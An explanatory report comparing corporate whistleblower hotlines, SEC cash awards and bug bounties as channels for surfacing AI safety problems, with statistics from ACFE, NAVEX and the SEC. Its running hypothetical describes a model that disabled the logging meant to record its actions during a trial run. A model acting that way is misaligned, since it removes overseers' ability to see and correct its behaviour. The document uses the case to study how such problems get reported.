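# Internal hotlines and external bounties for reporting AI safety problems

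## What hotlines and bounties are, and how to compare them

An internal hotline is a formal channel for reporting wrongdoing or danger, run by a company or by another firm it hires. In an external reward program, a body outside the reporter's chain of command receives such reports and pays for the useful ones. Finance, government contracting, car making and software have experience with one or both. Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, have much less. It is still unclear which mix of channels would reveal dangers that few people outside those companies can see.

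In a hypothetical example, such a company has just released a model along with a safety report, the public document that describes the model's tests and their results. An engineer there learns that one result is missing. In a trial run, the model switched off the logging that should have recorded its actions, and somebody decided to leave that out. This is a technical safety concern, meaning a worry about how a model behaves, or about how the company tests, secures or contains it, that takes expertise or inside access to judge.

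In *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), whistleblowers who went to a person instead of a formal channel most often chose their direct supervisor (32%). If the supervisor is the one who cut the result, the engineer can try the company's formal channel. Microsoft's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), directs employees to the company's existing reporting channels "with protection from retaliation and the option for anonymity". Employees may find OpenAI's channels less inviting. Those run through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company, as Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* pointed out in late 2025.

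Higher levels might include a board or an independent overseer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes this kind of escalation for outside evaluators who work inside AI developers. They would report first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to an independent oversight body if the matter is especially serious or stays unresolved, and in exceptional cases to the government.

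The engineer could also go to the government directly. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, widened whistleblower protection for staff at frontier AI companies, and the EU has opened a secure online tool for reports about AI. If the omission misled investors, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the securities markets, might pay for the tip. If the company used the report to sell the model to a government agency, the engineer might be able to file a qui tam suit, a lawsuit that a private person brings on the government's behalf in return for a share of the money recovered. The engineer could also go to the press, though in Transformer's experience whistleblowers do this as a last resort, nearly always after an official channel has failed them.

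ACFE's definition of a hotline includes text lines, dedicated email addresses and web forms as well as telephone lines, whether the company or an outside firm manages them. In its latest survey, twice as many tips came through web forms as by telephone. A hotline is internal if the employer decides what happens to the report, even if a hired call centre takes the call and sends its notes to the company.

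*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) defines a whistleblower program as a central office for a whole industry that receives, processes and investigates tips and offers some incentive, which may be money or only protection. External reward programs must offer money, but they also include programs that a company runs for people who do not work there.

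### Two things called a bounty

Brasseur calls the $104 million award a bounty in *SEC's latest whistleblower award worth note beyond $104M payout*. Software companies use the same word for a different kind of payment, and loose discussions of "bounties for AI safety" often confuse the two.

The SEC's payment is a whistleblower award, which is money a government pays a tipster, usually a percentage of the penalty it collects. To qualify, the tipster must voluntarily provide original information that leads to a successful enforcement action with sanctions above $1 million (SEC, *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025*, 2026). The award is 10 to 30% of the money collected. Better Markets (2025) reports that 62% of winners in fiscal 2024 were company insiders and 38% were outsiders. Investors and market observers can qualify.

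A bug bounty is a payment to an outsider who finds a flaw in a product and reports it privately. The product's maker usually pays the bounty. A report can qualify even if nobody broke a law. The finder needs skill and access to the product, and the maker can often check the claim by repeating the finder's steps.

The missing test result shows how much bug bounties and whistleblower awards differ. A patient outsider might get the released model to switch off its logging again, and a bug bounty could pay for that. But testing the model would not reveal that the company had seen the behaviour before release and left it out of the report. Showing that takes documents or a witness, the sort of evidence a whistleblower award pays for. The award, however, requires a violation and a penalty, and it is far from clear that the engineer can point to either.

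### Three measures

Surfacing share is the fraction of all known problems of a given kind that first came to light through a given channel. If a hotline, an auditor and a regulator all eventually hear of the same fraud, it counts only toward the one that heard first. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, divided up corporate frauds in roughly this way. Employees revealed 19%, industry regulators 16%, the media and the auditors 14% each, and the SEC 6%. These categories are based on who revealed the fraud rather than which channel they used, so the 19% doesn't show how many of those employees used a hotline. It is only a rough upper bound on the share that employees' hotline reports surfaced in that sample.

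False and unusable reports are harder to count because the category combines four different kinds of report. The engineer might have invented the missing result to harm a colleague. Or the engineer might have made an honest mistake, having never opened the appendix that contained the result. The report might be unsubstantiated because the test logs have vanished and the two people who ran the trial remember it differently. The investigator cannot confirm such a report, but it may still be true. Or the report might be entirely accurate, but no law required the company to publish the result. An agency that enforces the law can do nothing with that report, but anyone worried about the model would want to read it.

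Companies usually summarize this as a substantiation rate, the fraction of investigated reports that the investigator found wholly or partly true. A rate of 40% does not mean that the other 60% of reporters lied, or even that they were wrong.

Accurate reports of dangers that break no law deserve more attention in AI than they get in finance, where the rules are older and more extensive. An AI engineer could be right about a danger and have no legal protection for reporting it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes that existing whistleblower protections tend to apply only when the law covers the topic and the reporter follows the established procedure. Iskander Haykel of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, told Transformer that even a law protecting reports about public health might not clearly cover something like the risk from AI persuasion.

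Beri and Baker argue that the chance of a false report succeeding matters far more than the number of false reports. If false tips led to fines often enough, companies would expect to pay whether or not they obeyed the rules, and would lose a reason to obey them. That seems right for deterrence, but somebody still has to read the tips. The SEC received about 27,000 in fiscal 2025, about 12,000 of them from two individuals. Beri and Baker acknowledge this and call for a well-staffed office. For AI, the staff would also need to understand test code, and people with that skill are expensive to hire.

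Retaliation is harm an employer does to someone for reporting a problem, such as dismissal, demotion or a lawsuit. The natural measure is the fraction of reporters who suffer it, but a fair sample of reporters is hard to find. Beri and Baker found retaliation in 57 to 67% of their 30 cases (the range allows for unclear records). They drew the cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, and they warn that the sample leans towards famous people and includes only those whose tips succeeded. Such lists leave out employees whose managers thanked them and fixed the fault, as well as employees whose employers fired them before anybody listened. The figure therefore doesn't show how often ordinary reporters suffer retaliation.

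### Why the published figures do not line up

The biggest difficulty is that undiscovered problems can't be counted. Suppose a company has *N* real problems, a fraction *d* of them come to light, and a channel is the first to surface *k* of them. The channel's surfacing share is *k*/(*dN*), but researchers want to know *k*/*N*, and *d* is unknown. The value of *d* may also differ between industries, or from year to year within one company. To estimate it, researchers need an event unrelated to the channel that makes everyone look harder for problems. One example is the fall of the auditor Arthur Andersen after the Enron scandal, which brought sudden scrutiny on all its former clients. Such events are rare, and frontier AI has not had a comparable one.

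Each source also covers only some of the problems that people find. ACFE's best-known figure, that 43% of frauds came out through a tip, is based on 2,402 usable responses out of 10,276. Each examiner described the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The investigation had to be complete and the examiner reasonably sure of the culprit. This leaves out small frauds and unsolved ones, and ACFE says the data do not represent all cases. A restriction that matters more for AI is that every case is a fraud against the employer. A company wants to hear that someone is stealing from it, but may not want to hear that it left an awkward result out of a safety report, so a hotline that works well for reporting theft could do badly for reporting the omission.

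Employers also judge their own hotline cases. The office that marks a report "unsubstantiated" works for the organisation accused in it, and outsiders seldom see the file. This could lower the substantiation rate if the office protects managers, or raise it if the office investigates only the easy complaints and doesn't count the rest.

Award programs err in another direction, because they count only cases that ended in a penalty as successes. In fiscal 2025 the SEC paid awards to 48 people and issued final denials to 275. *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026) reports 65 awards worth more than $158 million in fiscal 2026. Dividing 48 by the 27,000 tips doesn't give the share of tips that were useful, because the SEC can pay an award only after an enforcement action, so a year's awards are mostly for older tips. The SEC also denies claims for reasons that don't make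 the information false, such as when staff never used it or the claimant sent it only after the agency had asked for it. The SEC can bar people who file three or more frivolous claims, and it barred five claimants in 2025, but that rule applies to claims for money and doesn't show how many of the original tips were true.

Finally, several people may report the same problem, and one person may try several channels in turn. In the case Brasseur describes, eleven people claimed a share of one award and seven received it. Half of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample made their first report inside the organisation, yet at least 83% made their last one outside it. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *SEC Announces More than $20 Million in Whistleblower Awards* (2017) reports that, of the SEC's award winners who were current or former employees, nearly 83% said they had reported internally, or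 understood that supervisors or compliance staff already knew, before they went to the agency. The SEC encourages internal reporting, since using the internal system first can raise an award. In many of the cases that an award program counts as its own, the company therefore had an earlier opportunity to act.

### A worked example

A hypothetical company has 100 real problems in a given year. Sixty are found: 30 first through the hotline, 10 first through a government reward program, and 20 through the company's own audits and tests. Forty stay hidden. Several people may report the same problem, so there are more true reports than problems.

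| | Hotline | Reward program |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 120 | 16 |
| Reports found true | 48 (40%) | 12 (75%) |
| Reports false or unconfirmed | 72 | 4 |
| Problems first surfaced | 30 | 10 |
| Share of the 60 known problems | 50% | 17% |
| Share of all 100 problems | 30% | 10% |
| Reporters who suffered retaliation | 6 (5%) | 4 (25%) |

The hotline finds three times as many problems. The reward program has far fewer false reports, and its staff read 1.6 reports for each new problem, while the hotline's staff read four. Which is better depends on whether leaving problems undiscovered is worse than spending more of investigators' time, and on which problems each one finds. If the program's ten problems all involve the executives who oversee the hotline, a better hotline would probably not have caught them.

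The retaliation row may make going to the government look riskier than it is. Perhaps three of those four people used the hotline first and lost their jobs before they contacted an agency. They would then appear in both columns, even though they lost their jobs because of the internal report.

If the company then disbands its auditors and testers, the 20 problems they would have found stay hidden. Only 40 problems are known, and the hotline's surfacing share rises from 50% to 75%, even though the hotline surfaces no more problems than before and the company is worse off.

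Suppose instead that the auditors stay, but the hotline's staff wrongly dismiss 12 true reports, including the only ones about 8 of the problems. The published substantiation rate falls to 30%. Five of the employees whose reports were dismissed each take a different problem to the government, which confirms all five. The number of known problems on record is now 57. The hotline gets credit for 22 of them (39%) and the reward program for 15 (26%), and 17 of the program's 21 reports are true. The program's share of known problems and the proportion of its reports that are true have both risen because the hotline got worse.

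## Corporate hotlines: what employees report and how much proves true

The hotline staff in that example wrongly dismissed 12 true reports. A true report can also get lost before anyone judges it, because it first passes through several people, nearly all of whom work for the employer.

Soltes (2018), in *The Difficulty of Being Good*, found that more than 90% of the large American companies he studied hired an outside firm to run their hotline, so an employee who fills in such a company's web form is usually writing to that firm. Practice is more mixed elsewhere. In *Building a Best-in-Class Whistleblower Hotline Program*, the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) reports that 41% of organisations keep the work entirely in-house and only 11% outsource it entirely.

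Soltes also meant to test phone lines, but he gave up because the quality of the notes varied so much between call takers. One company's line dropped his call after 11 minutes and then again after 13, both times while the call taker was looking for the PIN he would need to follow up his report.

The company then sorts the reports, a step called triage. A report may go to the general counsel, internal audit, human resources or the safety department, depending on its subject. One organisation told the IIA that a group from five departments meets regularly to assign cases and review results, and gives the chief executive statistics every quarter. Technical safety concerns are harder to sort. The engineer's report of a missing test result might go to the lawyers as a disclosure problem, or to human resources as a quarrel with a supervisor, and neither department is likely to have anyone who can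 read the logs.

Companies usually have their own staff investigate hotline reports, and a hotline achieves nothing if those staff don't follow up on the reports. Soltes quotes an audit manager at the security company ADT, whose hotline received more than 100 allegations of fraud a year. Before 2014, the manager wrote, nobody investigated them adequately. More than seven calls over two years had pointed to a single theft, which cost ADT over $100,000. If the company had acted on the first call, it might have lost only $7,000.

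The employer also decides what the investigation found, what to do about it and when the case is over. NAVEX, which sells hotlines and case-management software, publishes figures from its customers every year. Its *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. At the median organisation, a typical case took 28 days to close, a week longer than the year before. Between 15 and 25% of cases, depending on the subject, closed on the day they arrived. NAVEX warns that too often another department is still investigating such a case.

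An employee who makes a report may never learn the outcome. Companies worry about lawsuits and privacy, and one told Soltes that it "would not be able to share disciplinary action steps regarding another employee". That is understandable, but an employee who hears nothing can't tell whether the company fixed the problem or concealed it. Anonymous reporters have to log back in to see replies or answer questions. At the median organisation in NAVEX's data, only 31% of them did so even once.

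### Testing whether anyone answers

Companies have legal reasons to run a hotline whether or not they want the reports. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires listed American companies to give employees a confidential, anonymous way to raise concerns about accounting, and prosecutors can treat a company with an effective hotline more leniently. According to U4, an anti-corruption research centre, an EU directive requires internal channels at every organisation with 50 or more staff. Critics suspect that many hotlines exist mainly to protect the company in court.

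Soltes tested this by writing to the hotlines himself. *Paper Versus Practice* (2020), the published version of his study, covers nearly 250 companies drawn at random from the larger firms on the American stock market. He sent each one four messages over two months, in varying order, about manipulated accounts, bribery, harassment and discrimination. Experienced compliance officers checked that the messages sounded real, and found his first drafts too precise and too neatly formatted. Each message asked for advice about something that might be about to happen, so that no company would start a costly investigation into an invented offence. He gave the companies two weeks to respond and ignored automatic replies.

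A fifth of the companies had at least one obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected phone line, an email address that bounced or a link to the wrong page. About 10% did not respond in time. Most of those that replied asked for more details before giving advice. More worryingly, companies with signs of weak internal controls tended to answer the bribery message by telling Soltes he could go ahead, without asking for anything more. Thirteen percent of companies discouraged anonymous reports, and these companies were more likely to have weak controls or several recent violations.

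This is good evidence against the idea that most hotlines at big companies are only for show. Smaller companies may do worse, as Soltes acknowledges, since fewer of them have a compliance department. The test also covers only how a company replies to a question, which is much easier than investigating an accusation that can lead to the loss of a senior manager. Wells Fargo's hotline could easily have passed the test, even though its officers took no steps to follow up numerous reports that staff were opening fake customer accounts.

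Auditors don't normally check that a hotline works, and in the past regulators haven't either. Soltes suggests that the FBI make such test calls before prosecutors give a company credit for its hotline. A board or regulator could do the same cheaply at an AI company.

### How frauds come to light

Tips exposed 43% of the frauds in ACFE's survey, nearly three times the share exposed by the next most common method. Employees sent 55% of those tips, so employee tips exposed about 24% of all the frauds. Customers sent 21% of the tips and suppliers 11%.

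Hotlines didn't surface all of these, because ACFE also counts an informal report to a manager as a tip. It breaks down tips made through formal channels by type of channel, and tips made to a person by who received them, but it doesn't say how many tips fall into each group. Formal channels therefore surfaced less than 43% of the cases in this sample, possibly far less. Among whistleblowers who went to a person, only a few percent went first to the police or a regulator, which is unsurprising in a survey where the employer is always the victim.

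ACFE's sampling also favours internal channels. It surveyed certified fraud examiners online between July and September 2025, and 59% of the participants worked in-house for a single organisation. In-house examiners see the cases that reach their company, but may never work on a fraud that an employee takes straight to a regulator. Only 6% of the cases involved false financial statements.

Tips also exposed fraud later, after a median of 12 months, compared with 6 months for surveillance or monitoring. Frauds by owners and executives lasted a median of 23 months, compared with 8 months for those by ordinary employees. Senior people may be better at hiding fraud, but employees may also hesitate to report them.

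Organisations with a hotline lost a median of $100,000 per fraud and discovered it after 11 months (12 in another of ACFE's tables), compared with $150,000 and 17 months for organisations without one. This comparison, which ACFE presents under the heading "Hotline effectiveness", doesn't show that hotlines caused the difference.

However, companies with hotlines have many other safeguards too. In the survey, 85% of organisations with at least 100 employees had a hotline, compared with 24% of smaller ones, and the larger organisations were also more likely to have every other safeguard ACFE asked about. All 18 of these were associated with lower losses, by an average of 37%, slightly more than the hotline's 33%. An external audit of the accounts was associated with the same drop as a hotline, from $150,000 to $100,000, even though external auditors were the first to find very few of the frauds.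 Much of the difference probably comes from the kind of organisation that has hotlines and audits.

Hotlines may also change which frauds examiners hear about. Suppose half of all companies have a theft of $40,000 and the other half have one of $160,000. If only the larger thefts are discovered without hotlines, the median recorded loss is $160,000. If hotlines reveal all the thefts, the median falls to $100,000, even though the total amount stolen is the same.

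ACFE also overstates the effect of training by ignoring how common it is. Of the employees whose tips exposed a fraud, 71% had received fraud awareness training and 29% had not, and ACFE concludes that training makes an employee more than twice as likely to send such a tip. But 67% of the organisations in the survey trained their employees, so trained employees would have sent about two thirds of the tips even if training had no effect. After adjusting for this, the ratio of trained to untrained employees' likelihood of sending a tip is closer to 1.2 than 2.

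About 14% of organisations pay their own rewards to whistleblowers. Their median loss from fraud was $100,000, compared with $108,000 at other organisations, and they found frauds after 8 months instead of 12. These figures have the same weaknesses as the ones for hotlines, so they give little indication of what an AI company would gain by paying its own staff for reports.

### How many reports prove true

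Few hotline reports concern fraud. In NAVEX's data, 48% of reports concerned workplace conduct, which includes harassment, discrimination and rudeness. Accounting and auditing, the subject for which American law requires a reporting channel, made up 2.3%.

The median organisation received 1.65 reports per 100 employees, the highest figure NAVEX has recorded. The number depends partly on record keeping. The median was 2.36 for organisations that also log emails and conversations, and 1.06 for those that log only web and telephone reports. NAVEX leaves out organisations with fewer than ten reports in the year, so its figures exclude rarely used hotlines. It has a commercial interest in presenting more reporting as a good sign, but nobody else has a collection of reports this large.

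The median substantiation rate was 44%. A typical organisation with 1,000 employees would get 16 or 17 reports a year and confirm about seven of them. NAVEX defines an unsubstantiated report as one that investigation proves inaccurate. Reports with insufficient information go in a separate category, which the rate excludes. By these definitions, the other 56% should all be inaccurate, but they probably include some that investigators merely couldn't confirm.

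A tenth of organisations confirmed 8% or fewer of their reports, and another tenth confirmed 83% or more. The gap probably has more to do with what each organisation counts as a report and how hard it investigates than with how truthful its employees are.

The rates also vary by subject. These are NAVEX's 2025 figures for all organisations together, so they aren't directly comparable with the 44%, which is a median across organisations:

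| Subject of report | Share of all reports | Anonymous | Found wholly or partly true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imminent threat to people, animals or property | 0.4% | 7% | 83% |
| Product quality and safety | 0.7% | 18% | 69% |
| Workplace health and safety | 6.6% | 30% | 64% |
| Accounting, auditing and financial reporting | 2.3% | 29% | 46% |
| Harassment | 4.6% | 41% | 45% |
| Discrimination | 5.6% | 40% | 32% |
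| Retaliation | 1.2% | 31% | 16% |

Reports about safety are confirmed relatively often, probably because an investigator can inspect a blocked fire exit or a faulty machine. Harassment and discrimination more often come down to one person's word against another's. The engineer's missing test result would fit best under product quality and safety. If the logs survive, someone with the right skills could check the claim, so the 69% figure is mildly encouraging. But most of the reports behind that figure concern ordinary products that many people know how to inspect.

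Organisations don't always act on the reports they confirm. In NAVEX's data, they took no action on 22% of confirmed environmental, health and safety reports, compared with 6% of confirmed reports about theft or misuse of company assets. Some of the hazards may have been gone by the time the investigation finished. Companies may also care more about losing money than about other people's safety. The data can't separate these two explanations.

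A single year's rate can also mislead. The rate for accounting reports fell from 61% in 2024 to 46% in 2025. A change in the mix of organisations or in how they classify cases seems more likely to explain this than employees becoming so much worse at spotting accounting problems within a year.

Organisations confirmed, at least in part, 50% of named reports and 34% of anonymous ones. An investigator can go back to a named reporter with questions, but most anonymous reporters never return to the system. Some of the people whose anonymous reports were confirmed would presumably have said nothing if they had to give their names, so a company that refused anonymous reports would learn about fewer problems, even though it would confirm a larger share of the reports it received.

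Reports made outside the web and telephone channels, mostly in person, had the highest substantiation rate (60%, against 39% for web and 33% for telephone). Only 3% of them were anonymous. Managers may also log the conversations they find convincing and forget the rest, which would raise the rate without making the reports better.

*The Value & Storytelling of Compliance Data* (Welch and Penman, 2021) describes some less intuitive patterns in older NAVEX records. Secondhand reports were more likely to prove true than firsthand ones, perhaps because people who report what happened to themselves are often a party to the dispute. Reports with less detail were also more likely to prove true than reports with more. When a company called its system a "help line", it received more reports and confirmed a smaller proportion of them. A falling substantiation rate can therefore mean that employees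 have become more willing to speak up before they are certain, which a company should want when a danger would be hard to reverse.

### Complaints of retaliation

Retaliation has the lowest substantiation rate of any subject in NAVEX's data, at 16%. About 28,000 of the 2.37 million reports were about retaliation, so employers confirmed at most about 4,500, or one for every 500 reports of any kind. These figures don't show how often employees suffer retaliation for making a report.

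Employee surveys such as the Global Business Ethics Survey measure retaliation differently. They ask people who say they reported misconduct whether they experienced retaliation afterwards, and no investigator rules on the answers. Suppose 1,000 employees report misconduct and 200 of them believe a manager punished them for it. A survey that reached everyone would put the retaliation rate at 20%. Perhaps only 50 of the 200 file a complaint, since some have left and others no longer trust the office that handled their first report. The company investigates the 50 complaints and confirms eight. It has substantiated 16% of its retaliation complaints, and its records show retaliation against fewer than 1% of the people who reported misconduct. All of these figures are correct, but the survey counts everyone who believes they were punished, while the company counts only the complaints it confirmed.

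Both methods produce errors. Some survey respondents will blame their report for a bad review that they would have received anyway. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, also mention that employees who expect to lose their jobs might file frivolous reports to gain legal protection as whistleblowers. But confirming retaliation requires proving a motive, and a manager who demotes someone for speaking up will seldom write that down and can usually point to a reorganisation or a missed target. The company must also find against one of its own managers, and sometimes against itself.

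The 16% therefore probably understates the share of complaints that are justified, though NAVEX's data don't show by how much. NAVEX cautions that a low number of retaliation complaints does not necessarily mean a low risk of retaliation. Someone deciding whether to report would learn more from seeing how earlier reporters' pay, promotions and employment over the few years after they reported compared with those of similar colleagues. Companies hold those records and could publish the totals without naming anyone.

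### Hotline use and later lawsuits

A busy hotline could mean that a lot is going wrong at a company, or that its employees trust the hotline enough to use it. Stubben and Welch tried to find out which is more common. They obtained from NAVEX nearly two million reports that over 1,000 listed American companies had received between 2004 and 2017. They measured how actively each company used its system by the number of reports, the amount of information in them and how often managers opened them, then looked at the fines and lawsuits that followed. Companies with more reports should have more legal trouble later if reports mainly track misconduct, and less if reports help managers fix problems early.

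In the published study, companies with more internal reports later faced fewer and smaller government fines, and fewer and less costly major lawsuits. The best-known numbers come from an earlier version with 1.2 million reports, which Stubben and Welch (2018) summarised for *Harvard Business Review*. They compared companies one standard deviation apart in their use of the internal reporting system, roughly the difference between an average company and one that uses it more than five out of six companies do. The company with heavier use had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits in the following year and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years, the differences were 6.9% and 20.4%. In a post for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), they added that heavier use was not associated with more reports to regulators.

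This makes it hard to argue that more reports simply mean more wrongdoing, but it doesn't establish that hotlines prevent lawsuits. Stubben and Welch found that companies used their hotlines less if their managers were well protected from shareholders or their earnings showed signs of manipulation. Such companies would probably face more legal trouble even if their hotlines had no effect. The researchers adjusted for differences they could measure, but the accounts don't show whether a chief executive wants to hear bad news, and one who does probably also runs a more law-abiding company.

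A lack of hotline reports should worry a company's board. Many executives told Stubben and Welch that they aimed to have no reports at all, but a company can achieve that by not telling anyone the hotline exists. When 21st Century Fox was accused of ignoring misconduct by a television host, it replied that no employee had ever complained through its hotline. People familiar with the company said they had never heard the hotline discussed, according to a *New York Times* article that Soltes cites.

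The study is less informative about rare and technical dangers. Human resources matters made up 55% of the reports and accounting only 0.7%, so the results may mostly reflect workplace disputes that managers settled before anyone hired a lawyer. The accounting share fell after 2010, when Congress created the SEC's whistleblower awards. Some employees may have gone to the agency instead of the hotline, but the share would also have fallen if employees had begun to report harassment more often.

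## The SEC's cash awards for tips about securities violations

Congress created the SEC's whistleblower awards in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, its main response to the financial crisis. *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* (Wang, 2026) quotes the Senate committee behind the program, which recognised that people who report fraud often risk "career suicide" and wanted awards large enough to make up for that. By September 2024, the SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024). In the two years since, it has made another 113 awards worth about $218 million.

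### From a tip to a payment

A tipster usually files through the SEC's website. The information has to be original, which means it comes from the tipster's independent knowledge or independent analysis. Independent knowledge is facts that don't come from public sources, such as a false invoice that an employee saw. Independent analysis can draw on public information if it reveals something that isn't generally known, for example that the profits in a company's published accounts are impossible. Of the 47 people who won awards in fiscal 2024, 37 relied on knowledge, four on analysis and six on both. About 18 of the 47 were outsiders, so at least eight outsiders must have won with nonpublic facts alone, perhaps learned from doing business with the company.

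The engineer's tip about the missing test result would be based on knowledge, while a tip from a researcher who tested the released model and saw it switch off its logging would be based on analysis.

A tipster who wants to stay anonymous and still claim an award must hire a lawyer. The lawyer checks the client's identity, keeps a signed copy of the tip form and submits the tip. The SEC doesn't learn the client's name until it is about to pay the award. When it publishes its decisions, the SEC also blacks out the award percentage and the name of the case, because either could help an employer guess who sent the tip.

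A separate office in the enforcement division sorts the tips, along with every other complaint and referral, rather than the lawyers who run the award program. Tips, complaints and referrals totaled 53,753 in fiscal 2025, about half of them whistleblower tips, according to the law firm Orrick (2026).

When a case ends in sanctions above $1 million, the SEC posts a notice online, and anyone who thinks their information contributed has 90 days to apply for an award. Staff ask the investigators what each applicant added, then issue a preliminary decision that the applicant can contest. The commissioners make the final decision, and an unsuccessful applicant can appeal to a federal court.

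The SEC awards tipsters 10 to 30% of the money it collects. Since December 2020, it has started from the full 30% if that would come to no more than $5 million and the tipster did nothing to disqualify themselves, such as profiting from the fraud. In fiscal 2024 it applied this presumption in about 90% of the cases small enough to qualify. If an engineer's tip led the SEC to collect $10 million from an AI company for misleading investors about its tests, the engineer would probably receive $3 million. If the company went bankrupt before paying, the engineer would get nothing. In September 2025 the SEC granted an award to someone who had helped its staff understand complicated transactions, but paid nothing because it had not yet collected any money.

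Paying a percentage gives tipsters a reason to let a fraud grow. To counter this, the SEC reduces awards to people who delay unreasonably, which it did three times in fiscal 2024 and eight times in fiscal 2025. Outten & Golden's *SEC Whistleblower Awards in 2026* (2026) describes a person who received about $3.5 million after waiting at least 27 months to report. For about a year of that time, the person knew about the program and had a lawyer.

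### Telling the employer first

Employees can go straight to the SEC, but its rules are meant to ensure that they lose nothing by telling their employer first. Suppose the engineer reports to the company on 1 March and a colleague sends the SEC the same information on 1 April. If the engineer writes to the SEC by 29 June, within 120 days of the internal report, the SEC treats the engineer's tip as if it had arrived on 1 March, ahead of the colleague's.

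If the company investigates and reports its violations to the SEC, the information it provides also counts in the engineer's favour, as long as the engineer files within the same 120 days. In fiscal 2024 one person received more than $37 million after their persistent internal reports led their employer to investigate and report itself.

Compliance officers and internal auditors generally can't receive awards for what they learn at work, since finding violations is their job. They can qualify 120 days after telling the right people inside the company, or sooner if going to the SEC is necessary to prevent substantial harm to investors. In June 2026 a chief compliance officer received the full 30% under the second exception.

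The law against retaliation gives employees a reason to report to the SEC without waiting. Paul Somers, a vice president at the data-centre company Digital Realty, told senior managers, but not the SEC, that he suspected violations of securities law, and the company fired him. He sued under Dodd-Frank, which lets an employee go directly to federal court and recover double back pay. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against him. Dodd-Frank defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the SEC, and the Court held that only people who meet this definition can sue for retaliation under the act, even though an SEC rule had extended the protection to people who reported only internally.

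The Sarbanes-Oxley Act still protects staff at listed companies who report only to their employer, but less strongly than Dodd-Frank does. They must first complain to the Labor Department, within 180 days, and they can't recover double back pay. Someone who has reported to the SEC in writing can use Dodd-Frank even if the employer retaliated over an internal report and didn't know about the one to the SEC.

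The decision makes it risky to rely on the 120-day rule. The engineer can wait until June without losing a place in the queue, but if the company fires the engineer in April, writing to the SEC afterward won't secure Dodd-Frank's protection for that dismissal. The safest course is to write to the SEC before telling the company, or on the same day. Although an employer won the case, the ruling hurt employers that wanted a chance to fix problems before a regulator heard of them.

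### Contracts that keep people away from the SEC

An SEC rule forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the agency about a possible violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. To prove a breach, the SEC doesn't have to show that anyone kept quiet. Law360's *Evaluating the SEC's Rising Whistleblower Denial Rate* (2025) points out that many of the SEC's cases under the rule concerned agreements that could have stopped a report but hadn't.

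The SEC brought a record 11 cases in fiscal 2024 under its rule against impeding whistleblowers. The largest ended in an $18 million penalty for J.P. Morgan Securities, which had asked hundreds of clients to sign settlements that let them answer the SEC's questions but not contact it themselves. GQG Partners, an investment adviser, paid $500,000 for making 12 job candidates sign agreements that barred them from volunteering confidential information to the government. Seven listed companies paid a little over $3 million in total for agreements that, among other things, made employees give up any future award. The smallest of those penalties was $19,500, which would hardly deter a large company. Whistleblowers relied on the same rule in a 2024 complaint to the SEC about OpenAI's employment agreements.

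Between the program's start and September 2024, the SEC brought 32 cases about impeding reports but only five about retaliation. It is much easier to prove what a contract says than why a manager dismissed somebody. The SEC doesn't publish how many tipsters suffer retaliation, and outside researchers can't follow what happens to award winners because the agency keeps their names secret. The secrecy is necessary, but it means that the largest body of data on paid tips contains almost no information about how employers treat tipsters.

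### Two people and 33,000 tips

Two people sent over 14,000 of the 24,980 whistleblower tips that the SEC received in fiscal 2024. They sent nearly 7,000 the year before and about 12,000 the year after, which adds up to almost half of all tips over the three years. The SEC has not named them or described what they sent, but Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?* calls the usefulness of their tips questionable.

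| Fiscal year | Tips | From the two people | From everyone else | People awarded | Awarded per 1,000 tips | The same, without the two people's tips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,354 | nearly 7,000 | about 11,400 | 68 | 3.7 | 6.0 |
| 2024 | 24,980 | over 14,000 | about 11,000 | 47 | 1.9 | 4.3 |
| 2025 | about 27,000 | about 12,000 | about 15,000 | 48 | 1.8 | 3.2 |

The SEC made an award to one person for every 530 tips in fiscal 2024 and every 560 in fiscal 2025. Without two people who submitted a large share of the tips, the figures are about 230 and 310. Carlton Fields noted that tips from everyone else had levelled off at about 11,000 a year, but they rose by more than a third in fiscal 2025.

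A tip can be true and still earn no award, so these ratios don't show that over 99% of tips are false. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 tips, of which 600 are true. Of those 600, 300 describe bad conduct that securities law doesn't cover, 200 repeat what someone else has already sent, 60 concern frauds too small for a $1 million sanction, and 30 lead to investigations that the agency closes for lack of evidence. The remaining ten lead to large penalties, and four of those tipsters have received awards so far. The agency would have made the same four awards if the other 990 tips had all been false.

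The SEC also has limited staff. It closed 1,095 matters without enforcement action in fiscal 2025. The SEC (2026) filed 235 stand-alone enforcement actions in fiscal 2026. If everyone but the two prolific tipsters again sent about 15,000 tips, each true and about a different violation, fewer than 2% could have led to a case that year.

An award also doesn't mean that the tipster was the first to reveal the problem. In fiscal 2024, 27 of the 47 winners prompted the SEC to open an investigation or examination, while the other 20 helped with one already open. So only 57% of the winners could count towards the program's surfacing share, and some of those 27 may have reported the same fraud. Calculating that share would require the SEC to publish how each of its cases began.

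### Awards and denials since 2024

The average award was about $8.8 million in fiscal 2023, when one person received $279 million. It fell to $5.4 million in fiscal 2024 and $1.25 million in fiscal 2025. Smoak reports 65 awards worth more than $158 million for fiscal 2026, an average of about $2.4 million.

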